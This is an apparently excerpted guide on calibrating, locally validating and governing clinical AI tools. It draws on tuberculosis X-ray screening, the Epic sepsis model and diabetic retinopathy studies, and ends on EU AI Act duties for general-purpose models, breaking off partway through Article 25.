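The World Health Organization (WHO) sets thresholds starting from a predictive value instead of a cost ratio. Its *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) describes the tests WHO wants manufacturers to develop, whatever the technology. It updates a 2014 profile for "triage" tests, which sort patients who come to a health facility, and uses "screening" for testing in both facilities and communities.

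WHO's target is that 5% of the people a screening test flags have tuberculosis, because researchers have evaluated the confirmatory tests at about that prevalence and the tests' results may be harder to interpret below it. The whole sequence of tests should find at least 60% of all cases. WHO used modelling to define three kinds of test, with minimal values for populations where 1% have the disease and optimal values for populations where 0.25% do.

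| Kind of test | Minimal sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity | Predictive value of the minimal test at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, accurate in both respects | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% | 4.3% |
| One of two tests in sequence | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% | 2.2% before the second test |
| Single test, high specificity only | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% | 23% |

The last column is calculated with the formula above. The first test falls slightly short of 5%, and reaching 5% would require a specificity of about 83%. The minimal high-specificity test leads to diagnosis of only half of all cases. WHO accepts this if the test is cheap and easy enough to reach people whom existing services miss.

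By these standards, the invented software is not specific enough to be used alone in the van, but it could be the first of two tests. Suppose everyone the software flags then takes a different test with 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, 968 of 10,000 people will need a sputum test instead of 3,060. That is about 15 a day, which the laboratory can manage. However, the two tests together find only 77 of the 100 cases, compared with 90 for the software alone.

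The 5% target does not constrain software in the clinic, where 20% of all patients are ill. WHO advises that people with symptoms skip screening and go straight to a diagnostic test.

### Calibrating a threshold locally

WHO conditionally recommends that X-ray software may replace human readers in screening and triage for people aged 15 and over, based on low-certainty evidence. A guideline from WHO (2025) kept this recommendation in place. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports little difference in accuracy between three products and human readers. It also reports that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even with the same software at the same threshold, so WHO considers it essential to calibrate the threshold for each product, setting and population.

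WHO's toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (April 2021) explains how to choose a threshold for local use. A programme X-rays people like those it will serve and gives all of them a laboratory test, including those with low CAD scores. This can take thousands of participants where the disease is rare. An online tool then shows the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing costs at each possible threshold.

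The toolkit's fictional example shows that choosing the threshold with the lowest cost per case found can leave most cases undiagnosed. In prisons where 3% of inmates have tuberculosis and a confirmatory test costs $20, the lowest threshold misses 14 of roughly 3,000 cases and costs $614 per case found. The highest threshold costs only $327 per case found but misses 93% of cases. WHO concedes that the cost of missed diagnoses is "less concrete", and programmes using the tool have to put their own value on them.

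The best recent evidence on community screening comes from Uganda, where Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and a commercial product called qXR (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*). For most of the study, they asked anyone who scored at least 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a sputum sample. Among people with a valid test, only 2.5% of those who scored between 0.4 and 0.59 were positive, and only 24% of those who scored 0.9 or above, so the scores can't be read as probabilities.

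The table applies their accuracy estimates at four thresholds to the invented van. This is only an illustration, because WHO advises programmes not to rely on another country's figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Predictive value | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 90 | 1,624 | 5.2% | 26 |
| 0.26 | 83.5% | 91.0% | 84 | 891 | 8.6% | 15 |
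| 0.50 | 79.1% | 94.8% | 79 | 515 | 13.3% | 9 |
| 0.65 | 75.0% | 96.1% | 75 | 386 | 16.3% | 7 |

The manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.26 adds about 85 false alarms for each extra case found, and lowering it further to 0.1 adds about 114. If the programme thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it should stop near 0.26, where the laboratory can also handle the workload. These figures are rough because the sensitivity estimates have margins of about four percentage points either way. They also assume that 0.1% of people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis. If 0.3% did, sensitivity at the lowest threshold would be about 75%, not 90%.

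The Ugandan results also show why predictive value is a poor guide to setting the threshold. Among people with a valid test and a score of at least 0.1, 5.3% were positive, which would satisfy WHO. But only 0.8% of those who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 were positive, so finding each case in that group took about 127 tests. People with very high scores raised the average. A programme should use the predictive value to plan its laboratory work and explain results, and use the test results of people just above the threshold to decide whether to move it.

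Sung and colleagues set thresholds at the score where 2% of people would test positive, which means 50 tests for each case. They chose this because testing capacity was limited, but the formula shows that the choice treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who can't agree on a cost ratio can work backwards in the same way, since they may find it easier to say whether 50 tests per case is too many.

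Starting with a plausible threshold and adjusting it takes fewer resources. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Manila that started at 25 on a 100-point scale, to match radiologists' 35% referral rate for tests. Referrals rose to 37.5% within two weeks, so staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32. Referrals then fell from 32.6% to under 25%, and the share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

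If the people screened were otherwise similar, that last step avoided at least 76 referrals per 1,000 people and lost 7 cases, or about 11 referrals avoided for each case lost. By the Ugandan standard of 50 tests per case, the threshold may have been set too high. But the drop in cases could also be due to chance or a change in who came. The project referred only people who scored above the threshold for testing, so it could not count the cases it missed. This approach suits a programme that needs to start quickly, but it controls workload much better than it protects sensitivity.

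A programme cannot safely copy another programme's threshold. Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis organisation, warns that a score of 30 can't be assumed to mean the same thing in two different products, and that versions of one product can also differ. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024), a comparison of 12 products on South African data, reports that there is no standard threshold across products and populations. Sung and colleagues note that 90% sensitivity required a threshold of 0.18 in that survey but about 0.1 in Uganda.

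### Fairness when groups differ in base rate

A threshold also affects how the software treats different groups. In Uganda, screening found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women, which are the groups' base rates. Suppose the van screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women with these base rates, using software that has 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity for both.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 120 | 30 |
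| True flags | 108 | 27 |
| False flags | 790 | 798 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 3.3% |

The software is fair in the sense that detection rates for ill patients and false alarm rates for healthy patients are the same for both sexes. Yet a flagged man is nearly four times as likely to be ill as a flagged woman. To give women the same predictive value at the same sensitivity, the company would have to cut false flags among women to 198, a specificity of 98%. Healthy men would then be four times as likely as healthy women to get a false alarm.

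Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it removes false alarms altogether. The odds that a flagged person is ill equal the odds before the test multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). If two groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, the multiplier is the same, so different odds before the test must lead to different odds after it. Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value can therefore all be equal only if the base rates are equal or the software raises no false alarms. (They would also be equal if it found no cases, which is no use to anyone.)

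Sung and colleagues tried another definition of fairness: testing everyone whose risk is above the same level. At the 2% level, the threshold was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. With specificity held at 96.1%, sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9%. Setting separate thresholds by sex alone brought no statistically significant gain.

The gain was uneven between men and women. Judging by their results for each range of scores, a single threshold of 0.6 would catch 83% of the known cases in men and 80% in women. Thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, close to those they derived for each sex, would catch 87% and 75%. Someone who cares only about the total number of cases found can defend the separate thresholds, since they direct tests to where more of the disease is. An ill woman with a score of 0.7 might reasonably object, because the single threshold would catch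 her case and the separate ones would miss it.

The choice depends mostly on what happens to a person after a flag. In the van, a flag leads to a test and treatment, and the worst outcome is to miss someone, so equal sensitivity should come first. If a flag led to compulsory isolation, healthy people would suffer most from mistakes, and equal specificity would matter more. In the clinic, a doctor uses the flag as evidence, so she needs to know if it is less reliable for women. The programme should also check that the difference in base rates is real, because women's recorded rate would be too low if they found it harder to cough up a usable sample.

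Equal error rates would not guarantee fair access. NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. A van with steep steps and no ramp would be an example.

### Privacy and checks by subgroup

Checking whether the software works for people with HIV requires knowing who has HIV. The check is worthwhile because WHO's toolkit reports lower specificity in this group. But in a village where people recognise everyone in the queue, asking about HIV could drive some people away. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues did not know the HIV status of 45% of participants and could not use it to set thresholds.

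NIST warns that techniques to protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. Suppose the van finds five people who have both HIV and tuberculosis, and the software flagged four of them, for a measured sensitivity of 80%. If a privacy technique randomly raises or lowers that count by one, the reported sensitivity becomes 100% or 60%, which is too inaccurate to be useful. With 400 flagged out of 500, the same change would move the result by only 0.2 percentage points.

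The decision should therefore depend heavily on the size of the group, the harm that disclosure could do, and whether the data exist somewhere safer. With five cases, the programme would learn almost nothing about sensitivity even without the added noise, so it would be collecting HIV status from thousands of people with little benefit. A separate study at an HIV clinic would be better, because staff there already know each patient's status and can ask for consent. Until the results arrive, the programme could offer a radiologist's reading to anyone at the van who wants one, without recording why. The programme should check results by age and sex in the van itself, because those groups are large and the information is hardly secret.

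Privacy can also conflict with logging. WHO's product profiles call for programmes to keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but an investigator may need the record of a wrongly cleared person many months later. A programme can store results under a code number, keep the list of names separately, and delete that list once there has been enough time for missed cases to be discovered.

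### Explanation and accuracy

NIST mentions a possible trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output and what it means to the user. Suppose the company offers a simpler model that shows which features of an image led to each result but has 85% sensitivity instead of 90%. In the van, it would miss five more people in every 10,000. Nobody looks at the cleared images, so nobody would see the explanations that might expose those mistakes. The more accurate model is therefore the better choice for the van.

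In the clinic, the simpler model would miss 10 more cases per 1,000 patients, but the doctor reads every image. If an outline around a suspicious shadow helps her notice disease, she might find more cases with the simpler model than with the more accurate one. The clinic should compare her results with each model before choosing. If the explanations don't improve her readings, they don't justify a loss of accuracy, at least for diagnosis.

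Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for explainability when a person has a right or a practical need to challenge the decision. For example, when software refuses a bank customer a housing loan, she can correct a mistake in her records only if she knows that it affected the result.

People flagged in the van mostly need a different kind of explanation, and providing it does not reduce accuracy. At a predictive value of 3%, the nurse can tell them that about 97 of every 100 people with this result do not have tuberculosis.

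### Recording the choice

According to NIST, analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in the context. NIST wants organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify. In its Map chapter, NIST advises them to analyse and document the trade-offs for the proposed context of use and to plan "traceable actions", such as reducing the impact or withdrawing the system, so that managers can make an informed decision.

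NIST does not provide a form for this. The screening programme could use a table like the one below, in which the limits are invented examples, and add the software version, the date and the names of the people who decided.

| Conflict | Choice and reason | Action if the choice proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases or limiting false alarms | Highest sensitivity that keeps flags to 20 a day, because late sputum tests delay treatment | Screen fewer people if the queue exceeds three days; suspend screening if it exceeds ten |
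| Equal sensitivity or equal predictive value for men and women | One threshold for both, because a miss does more harm than a test | Review the threshold if sensitivity differs by more than 10 points |
| Privacy or checks by HIV status | No HIV records in the van, because the numbers are too small to justify the risk | Stop clearing people by software alone in areas with high HIV rates if the clinic study finds poor sensitivity |
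| Explanation or accuracy | The more accurate model, because nobody views cleared images | Reconsider if a radiologist starts to read them |

A gap of 10 points between men and women could easily arise by chance, because there are only 30 ill women in every 10,000. The programme would have to combine results from several vans or a longer period before acting on such a gap.

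## Testing the system where it will be used

The screening programme has chosen its limits, but the company measured its software's 90% sensitivity on other people and machines. Local validation means testing a system on the people, data and workflow of the place that will use it, to find out whether results from elsewhere still hold. It makes sense to begin with checks that cost little and put no patient at risk. The programme would compare the company's test population with its own, test the software on local records, run it silently beside current practice, pilot it with real users, and then decide whether to adopt it. It can stop as soon as one of these steps rules the software out.

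### Comparing the two populations on paper

The company should be able to say whom it tested, which machines it used, how it determined who was ill, and which images it left out. For the invented software, the comparison might look like this.

| | Company's test | Screening van |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hospital patients with a cough | Anyone aged 15 or over |
| Share with tuberculosis | 50% | 1% |
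| X-ray machine | Fixed | Portable |
| Proof of disease | Opinion of two radiologists | Sputum test |
| Unreadable images | Removed before the test | Retaken, then sent to a radiologist |

Several of these differences make the software look better. Patients with a cough tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Two radiologists can agree only on disease that shows on an X-ray, so the company's test contained none of the cases that an X-ray misses. The company also removed unreadable images, which excluded some of the hardest cases. Sensitivity in the van will therefore probably be below 90%, and the programme could reasonably ask the company for a better test before spending any of its own money.

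Published research may not make up for a lack of testing where the system will be used. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026), a paper on X-ray screening for tuberculosis, cites an early review that found studies often used data from a single source and rarely fixed their thresholds in advance.

### Testing on local records

A comparison on paper can suggest that accuracy will fall, but not by how much. A deployer can measure any drop by running the software on past cases with known outcomes.

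The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

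With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Staff had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients it flagged, which left 183 whom an alert might have helped.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the Michigan team used official diagnostic criteria, while Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The two accounts differ, but in both, Epic measured success against what hospitals did or recorded. The model also used antibiotics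 as a predictor, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun treatment. A careful reader could have found the difference in definitions without testing the model, but local records were needed to measure how much worse the results were.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that tests at other hospitals gave Epic's first sepsis model AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. It outperformed the first version at all four, but the results still varied widely.

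| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0–100) at which the model finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic sensibly advises against relying on the model's scores that early. Counting these patients as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The size of this group depends partly on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works, which no developer can know in advance.

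### Running the software silently

In a silent run, the software processes live cases while staff work as before, without seeing its results. The run shows how often the software rejects an image, how many alerts it would send on an ordinary day, and whether the data arrive in time, which is hard to test on old records because they are usually already complete. There can be more alerts than flagged patients, because the software may raise many about the same person. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the model scores each patient again every 15 minutes. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, but staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis.

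Running silently also keeps the software from influencing its own test. In the same study, patients counted as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which then makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed since the new version arrived, which is reassuring. The best time for a deployer to test a system silently is before putting it into use, when staff don't yet depend on it.

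*Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026) describes something close to a silent run at a clinic in Mozambique for people with advanced HIV. Software scored every X-ray for tuberculosis, but clinicians read the images themselves and made decisions independently of the score. The researchers then compared the scores with the recorded diagnoses. One weakness of this design is that a patient whose tuberculosis the clinicians missed would count as healthy.

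Silent tests can also compare several products at once. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three Indian products on 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh, without altering their care. The products look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Specialists found it in 27% of the eyes they could grade. One product flagged it in 89% of all eyes, and specificity across the three ranged from 14% to 96%. A fourth, FDA-approved product dropped out because its specificity was low in an interim analysis. Its approval in the US evidently did not guarantee good results with these clinics' patients and low-cost cameras.

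For the van, a radiologist elsewhere could keep reading every image while the software ran unseen. In two weeks the software would process images from about 1,500 people, enough to show how many it flags each day and whether the van's weak mobile signal delays results. Only about 15 of them would have tuberculosis, far too few to measure sensitivity. The programme should also decide in advance what to do when the software gives a very high score to somebody the radiologist has cleared. Sending a probable case home to avoid disrupting the experiment would be wrong, so a second radiologist should check those images the same day.

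### Piloting with real users

A pilot gives the system's results to a few users, under supervision, to see what they do with them. In Thailand, Google supplied 11 clinics with a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Nurses there used to send photographs to specialists and wait up to 10 weeks for an answer. The software could in principle give one in 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched the nurses work and interviewed them.

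The clinics could not always produce images of the quality that the model required. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, and clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each image, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

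A silent run would have revealed the rejected images and the slow connection, but not that patients lost a day's work for an unnecessary appointment or that nurses grew frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were fine. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The pilot also let nurses identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner.

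The model could be accurate despite these problems. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and measured 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease. The specialists who checked each image had a sensitivity of 84.8%. Those figures alone would have given a health ministry no reason to expect trouble in the clinics.

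Images that the software cannot grade have remained a problem. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined images from 4,537 patients whom Google's system had screened at 45 sites. The system detected severe disease with 97.0% sensitivity but could not grade 20.9% of the images, compared with 13.1% for specialists. Among patients over 60, it could not grade about a third.

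The product that Duggal and colleagues chose had the opposite fault. At the rural health centre where they used it, it accepted 46 of the 50 eyes whose images specialists considered unreadable, many of them because of cataracts. Accepting such images avoids unnecessary journeys but gives some patients unreliable results.

Before that, a two-week pilot had exposed faults in the internet connection and the reporting of results, which the team fixed. A later problem was outside the software. The team could confirm that only nine of the 64 people with a referral had gone for it, and five of those nine ended up at places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. For the screening van, this would be a good reason to collect sputum on the spot.

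Where the user has to describe a problem to the system, a test without users can be badly misleading. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford by Bean and colleagues, almost 1,300 volunteers received written medical scenarios and had to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3, and the others used whatever method they liked, mostly a search engine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives these results:

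| | Correct condition | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 95% | More than 56% |
| Volunteers with a model | Less than 35% | About 44% |
| Volunteers with a search engine or other method | More than 40% | Not given |

The volunteers tended to give the models information in pieces, and sometimes ignored a correct answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When one volunteer described the "worst headache ever", GPT-4o correctly advised urgent care. When another, with the same kind of bleeding in the brain, described a "terrible headache", the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended a dark room.

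The trial used models from late 2024. Current models are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing details, so these percentages probably don't apply to them. But a higher score on medical questions would not show that a newer model works well with patients, because the three models in the trial already had the knowledge to answer most of the questions. Anyone who offers a newer model to patients has to test it with people like those patients. Even this trial fell short of a pilot, because the volunteers were acting out someone else's symptoms and were not ill or frightened.

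### How many people a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people in the test who have the disease. For a 95% confidence interval, the number required is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 139 people with tuberculosis. The clinic, where 20% of patients are ill, can expect to find that many among 695 patients. The van would have to screen 13,900 people, which takes 93 days at 150 a day. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple these numbers.

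Specificity is much quicker to measure in the van. Estimating a specificity of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes 323 healthy people, and that many visit the van in just over two days. Staff don't need to test them all for tuberculosis, because 99% of visitors are healthy, so the share the software flags (30.6%) is almost the same as the false alarm rate (30%).

Measuring sensitivity requires establishing who is ill, which is often harder than finding enough people. At 20 sputum tests a day, the laboratory would need 695 working days to test all 13,900 people. If it tested only the people the software flags, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, however many cases the software missed.

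Testing a random tenth of the cleared people as well would give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. The software would clear about 9,650 people, 14 of them ill, so the sample would probably contain one or two cases. The programme would estimate sensitivity at 100% if the sample contained no cases and at 81% if it contained three. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues found 382 people with a positive test and still had to rely on an assumption about those with the lowest scores.

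A local hospital could instead invite 139 patients with confirmed tuberculosis to have an X-ray on the van's portable machine. This might take weeks rather than years. But many of them would have gone to hospital because they felt ill, so the result would probably overstate the software's sensitivity in the van. If the software fell short even on these patients, the programme could reject it at once.

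When a test produces no failures, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, so a different calculation is needed. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If the software finds all 60 cases in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 5%.

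Brant and colleagues report that no patient with severe eye disease in their Indian sample went without a referral, which they describe as a clinically important miss rate of 0%. The sample contained 146 such patients, so by the same rule the true rate could be about 2%. They estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019. At a miss rate of 2%, it would have missed roughly 450 more.

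Both calculations assume that cases are independent and resemble those to come. In Chandigarh, Duggal and colleagues counted each eye as a separate case. The product they chose had an estimated sensitivity of 68%, with an interval from 60% to 76%, based on 133 eyes with disease. The real uncertainty was greater, because a person's two eyes tend to have the same disease and camera problems. Similarly, the van programme would learn less from 139 cases in a single mining town than from 139 cases across the district.

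### Making the decision

The programme should write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results, including whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval has to meet the requirement. Suppose it wants to be confident that sensitivity is at least 85%, and the software finds 120 of 139 cases. The estimate is 86%, but the interval runs from about 81% to 92%. The software has not passed, although its true sensitivity could still be 85% or higher. The programme could extend the test, keep a radiologist reading the cleared images, limit the software to people for whom it works well, or reject it.

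Evaluators who test several products without first fixing a requirement can easily end up choosing the best one even if it is not good enough. The product that Duggal and colleagues chose had the best overall accuracy of the three. But they acknowledge that its sensitivity of 68% was well below 85%, the benchmark that the FDA set in the main trial of another system for the same disease.

Local results also need checking. Duggal and colleagues report 99.6% sensitivity and 64.7% specificity for any retinopathy while the health centre was using the product. But the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the specialists found it in 189, so the software cannot have detected more than about 66% of cases. The two percentages were almost certainly swapped. If so, sensitivity in use was about 65%, and the earlier local validation, which found 68%, had predicted it rather well. Sensitivity was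 higher, at 79%, for disease serious enough to need a referral.

A decision applies only to the version that the deployer tested. The company in the Indian study spent four months changing its product between the validation and its use at the health centre. The results were similar, but nobody could have known that beforehand. A system that passes still needs checks, and WHO advises programmes to keep comparing tuberculosis software with human readers and laboratory results after they introduce it.

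### Real-world testing in standards

The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has a clause on testing in real-world conditions. CEN defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The EU AI Act's definition refers only to "real-world conditions", which CEN has replaced with the system's "intended context of use or deployment environment". A trial in any working clinic might meet the Act's definition. Under the draft, if the system is intended for use in a van, an assessor would learn little from a trial in a clinic, because that is a different context of use.

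CEN notes that such testing can cover non-technical matters, including usability, and may require participants' informed consent. A silent run or pilot in the van would fit the definition, but a test on old records in the company's office probably would not. The draft also calls for a written test plan with objectives, means and a schedule. It is written for developers, so a company that wants to follow it needs a deployer willing to host the tests.

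NIST has concentrated on how people and AI applications interact. Its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI (ARIA) tests applications at three levels. According to NIST's evaluation plan, model testing confirms what an application can do, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing investigates "how people engage with AI in regular use". *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: avoiding television spoilers, planning meals and finding a route.

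NIST (2025) combined expert annotators' judgements with the impressions of people who tried the applications. Having both is useful because someone who found a meal planner helpful may not have noticed that it ignored an allergy. But NIST calls the conditions only "quasi-real world", and a failure such as revealing a television spoiler does little harm. The pilot shows that the method is workable, but not how well it would predict problems in a clinic or a bank.

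In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, so other organisations can now try one. In a separate report on systems already in use, NIST records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies.

### Can small deployers afford it?

Local validation may seem affordable only for large hospitals and technology companies. At $20 per sputum test, the price in WHO's fictional prison example, testing 13,900 people would cost $278,000, excluding staff pay. Brant and colleagues, whose study was supported by Google, describe their own checks as costly. Carnimeo, Min and colleagues, who studied the tuberculosis project in Manila, say the full calibration study in WHO's toolkit could be impractical for some screening programmes. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that even US health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools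 without validating them.

The objection holds for measuring sensitivity where a disease is rare, which is the most expensive step, but it is much weaker against the others. Comparing two populations on paper takes an afternoon, and staff on the van can measure its false alarm rate in a few days. The project in Manila ran 641 of its earlier X-rays through the software to see how many people would be sent for testing at each threshold. Later results showed that the manufacturer's recommended threshold would have missed 88 of 340 cases, so the local work was worthwhile. Stop TB Partnership lists four ways to choose a threshold, from "set and forget" to the full study, and a small programme can pick one in between.

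Sharing test sites can spread the cost of testing. In northern India, one research team tested the eye-screening products around Chandigarh, and a health centre in another district then used the best one. The test result held there too, probably because both places used the same camera model and trained its operators. Sharing is riskier when such conditions differ. The four US health systems used the same sepsis model for the same purpose, but the threshold score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across them.

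Deployers can also pool their results. Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed each health system separately and combined only the findings, so no patient data left any of them. Ten vans that each found 14 people with tuberculosis would together have the 140 cases they need. The pooled result would be an average across all ten. With 14 cases, a single van's own estimate has a margin of about 16 points either way, so nobody could tell whether a van that found 75% of its cases had a problem or was just unlucky. Pooling works best when the vans have similar machines and visitors, and when they report results by machine and age group as well as in total.

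The third possibility is help from the developer, which has the most expertise and will earn money from the sale. In India, a panel of US eye specialists graded about 400 images each quarter, which no village clinic could arrange for itself. But a developer also has an interest in a good result, and choices that seem technical can affect it. Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google, included only images on which all three graders agreed. That makes the answers more reliable but may leave out the most difficult cases. The deployer can protect itself by choosing the patients and withholding the correct answers until the software has given its own. In Chandigarh, only the optometrist who uploaded the images, and not the companies, had direct access to them.

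Deployers who still can't find out how many cases the software misses can use it in a way that doesn't depend on the answer. If the software only decides which images a radiologist reads first, a low sensitivity will delay some diagnoses but will not send anyone home untreated. This is slower and more expensive than letting the software clear people by itself, but a programme that can't check for missed cases has no good reason to assume there are few.

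## Setting requirements for general-purpose models

Every requirement for the screening van started from a statement of what the software was for. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, has no such statement. Its developer sells it for writing, programming, translation and whatever else customers think of, so the developer cannot know in advance whom a mistake will harm or how badly. The firm that later uses the model for a particular purpose can judge this better, but it usually knows little about how the developer trained the model or where it fails.

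For example, a hypothetical parcel company receives 4,000 applications a year for warehouse and driving jobs. It pays for access to a general-purpose AI assistant and wants its engineers to adapt it to screen applicants.

### Duties on models and duties on systems

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which adds the interface and other parts people need to use it. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks, according to the definition reproduced in the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024). According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The two sets of duties can fall on different firms, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*.

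The model's developer has to document how it trained and tested the model, and tell firms that build on it what the model can and cannot do. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning the harm these models could cause on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice explains how. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the code's commitments, which requires a developer to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Parliament briefing says that following the code brings no presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

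None of this requires the developer to show that its model is good at choosing warehouse staff, because that question arises only for a system intended for that purpose.

A firm that alters a model can become the developer of a new one. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the Commission's test, which is whether the change used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Suppose the developer trained the original on 5 trillion tokens. Computation rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so a firm would reach the threshold at about 1.7 trillion tokens. If the parcel company adjusted the model using 20,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 20 million tokens, or 0.0004% of the original amount.

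The company would therefore be far below the threshold for a new model, although its change could affect who gets a job. It could even turn the assistant into a screening tool by writing a page of instructions, without any training. The rules for systems cover such changes because they are based on a system's intended purpose.

### Article 25

Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the text of the article as amended in July 2026, a deployer or other firm takes on the developer's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

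- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
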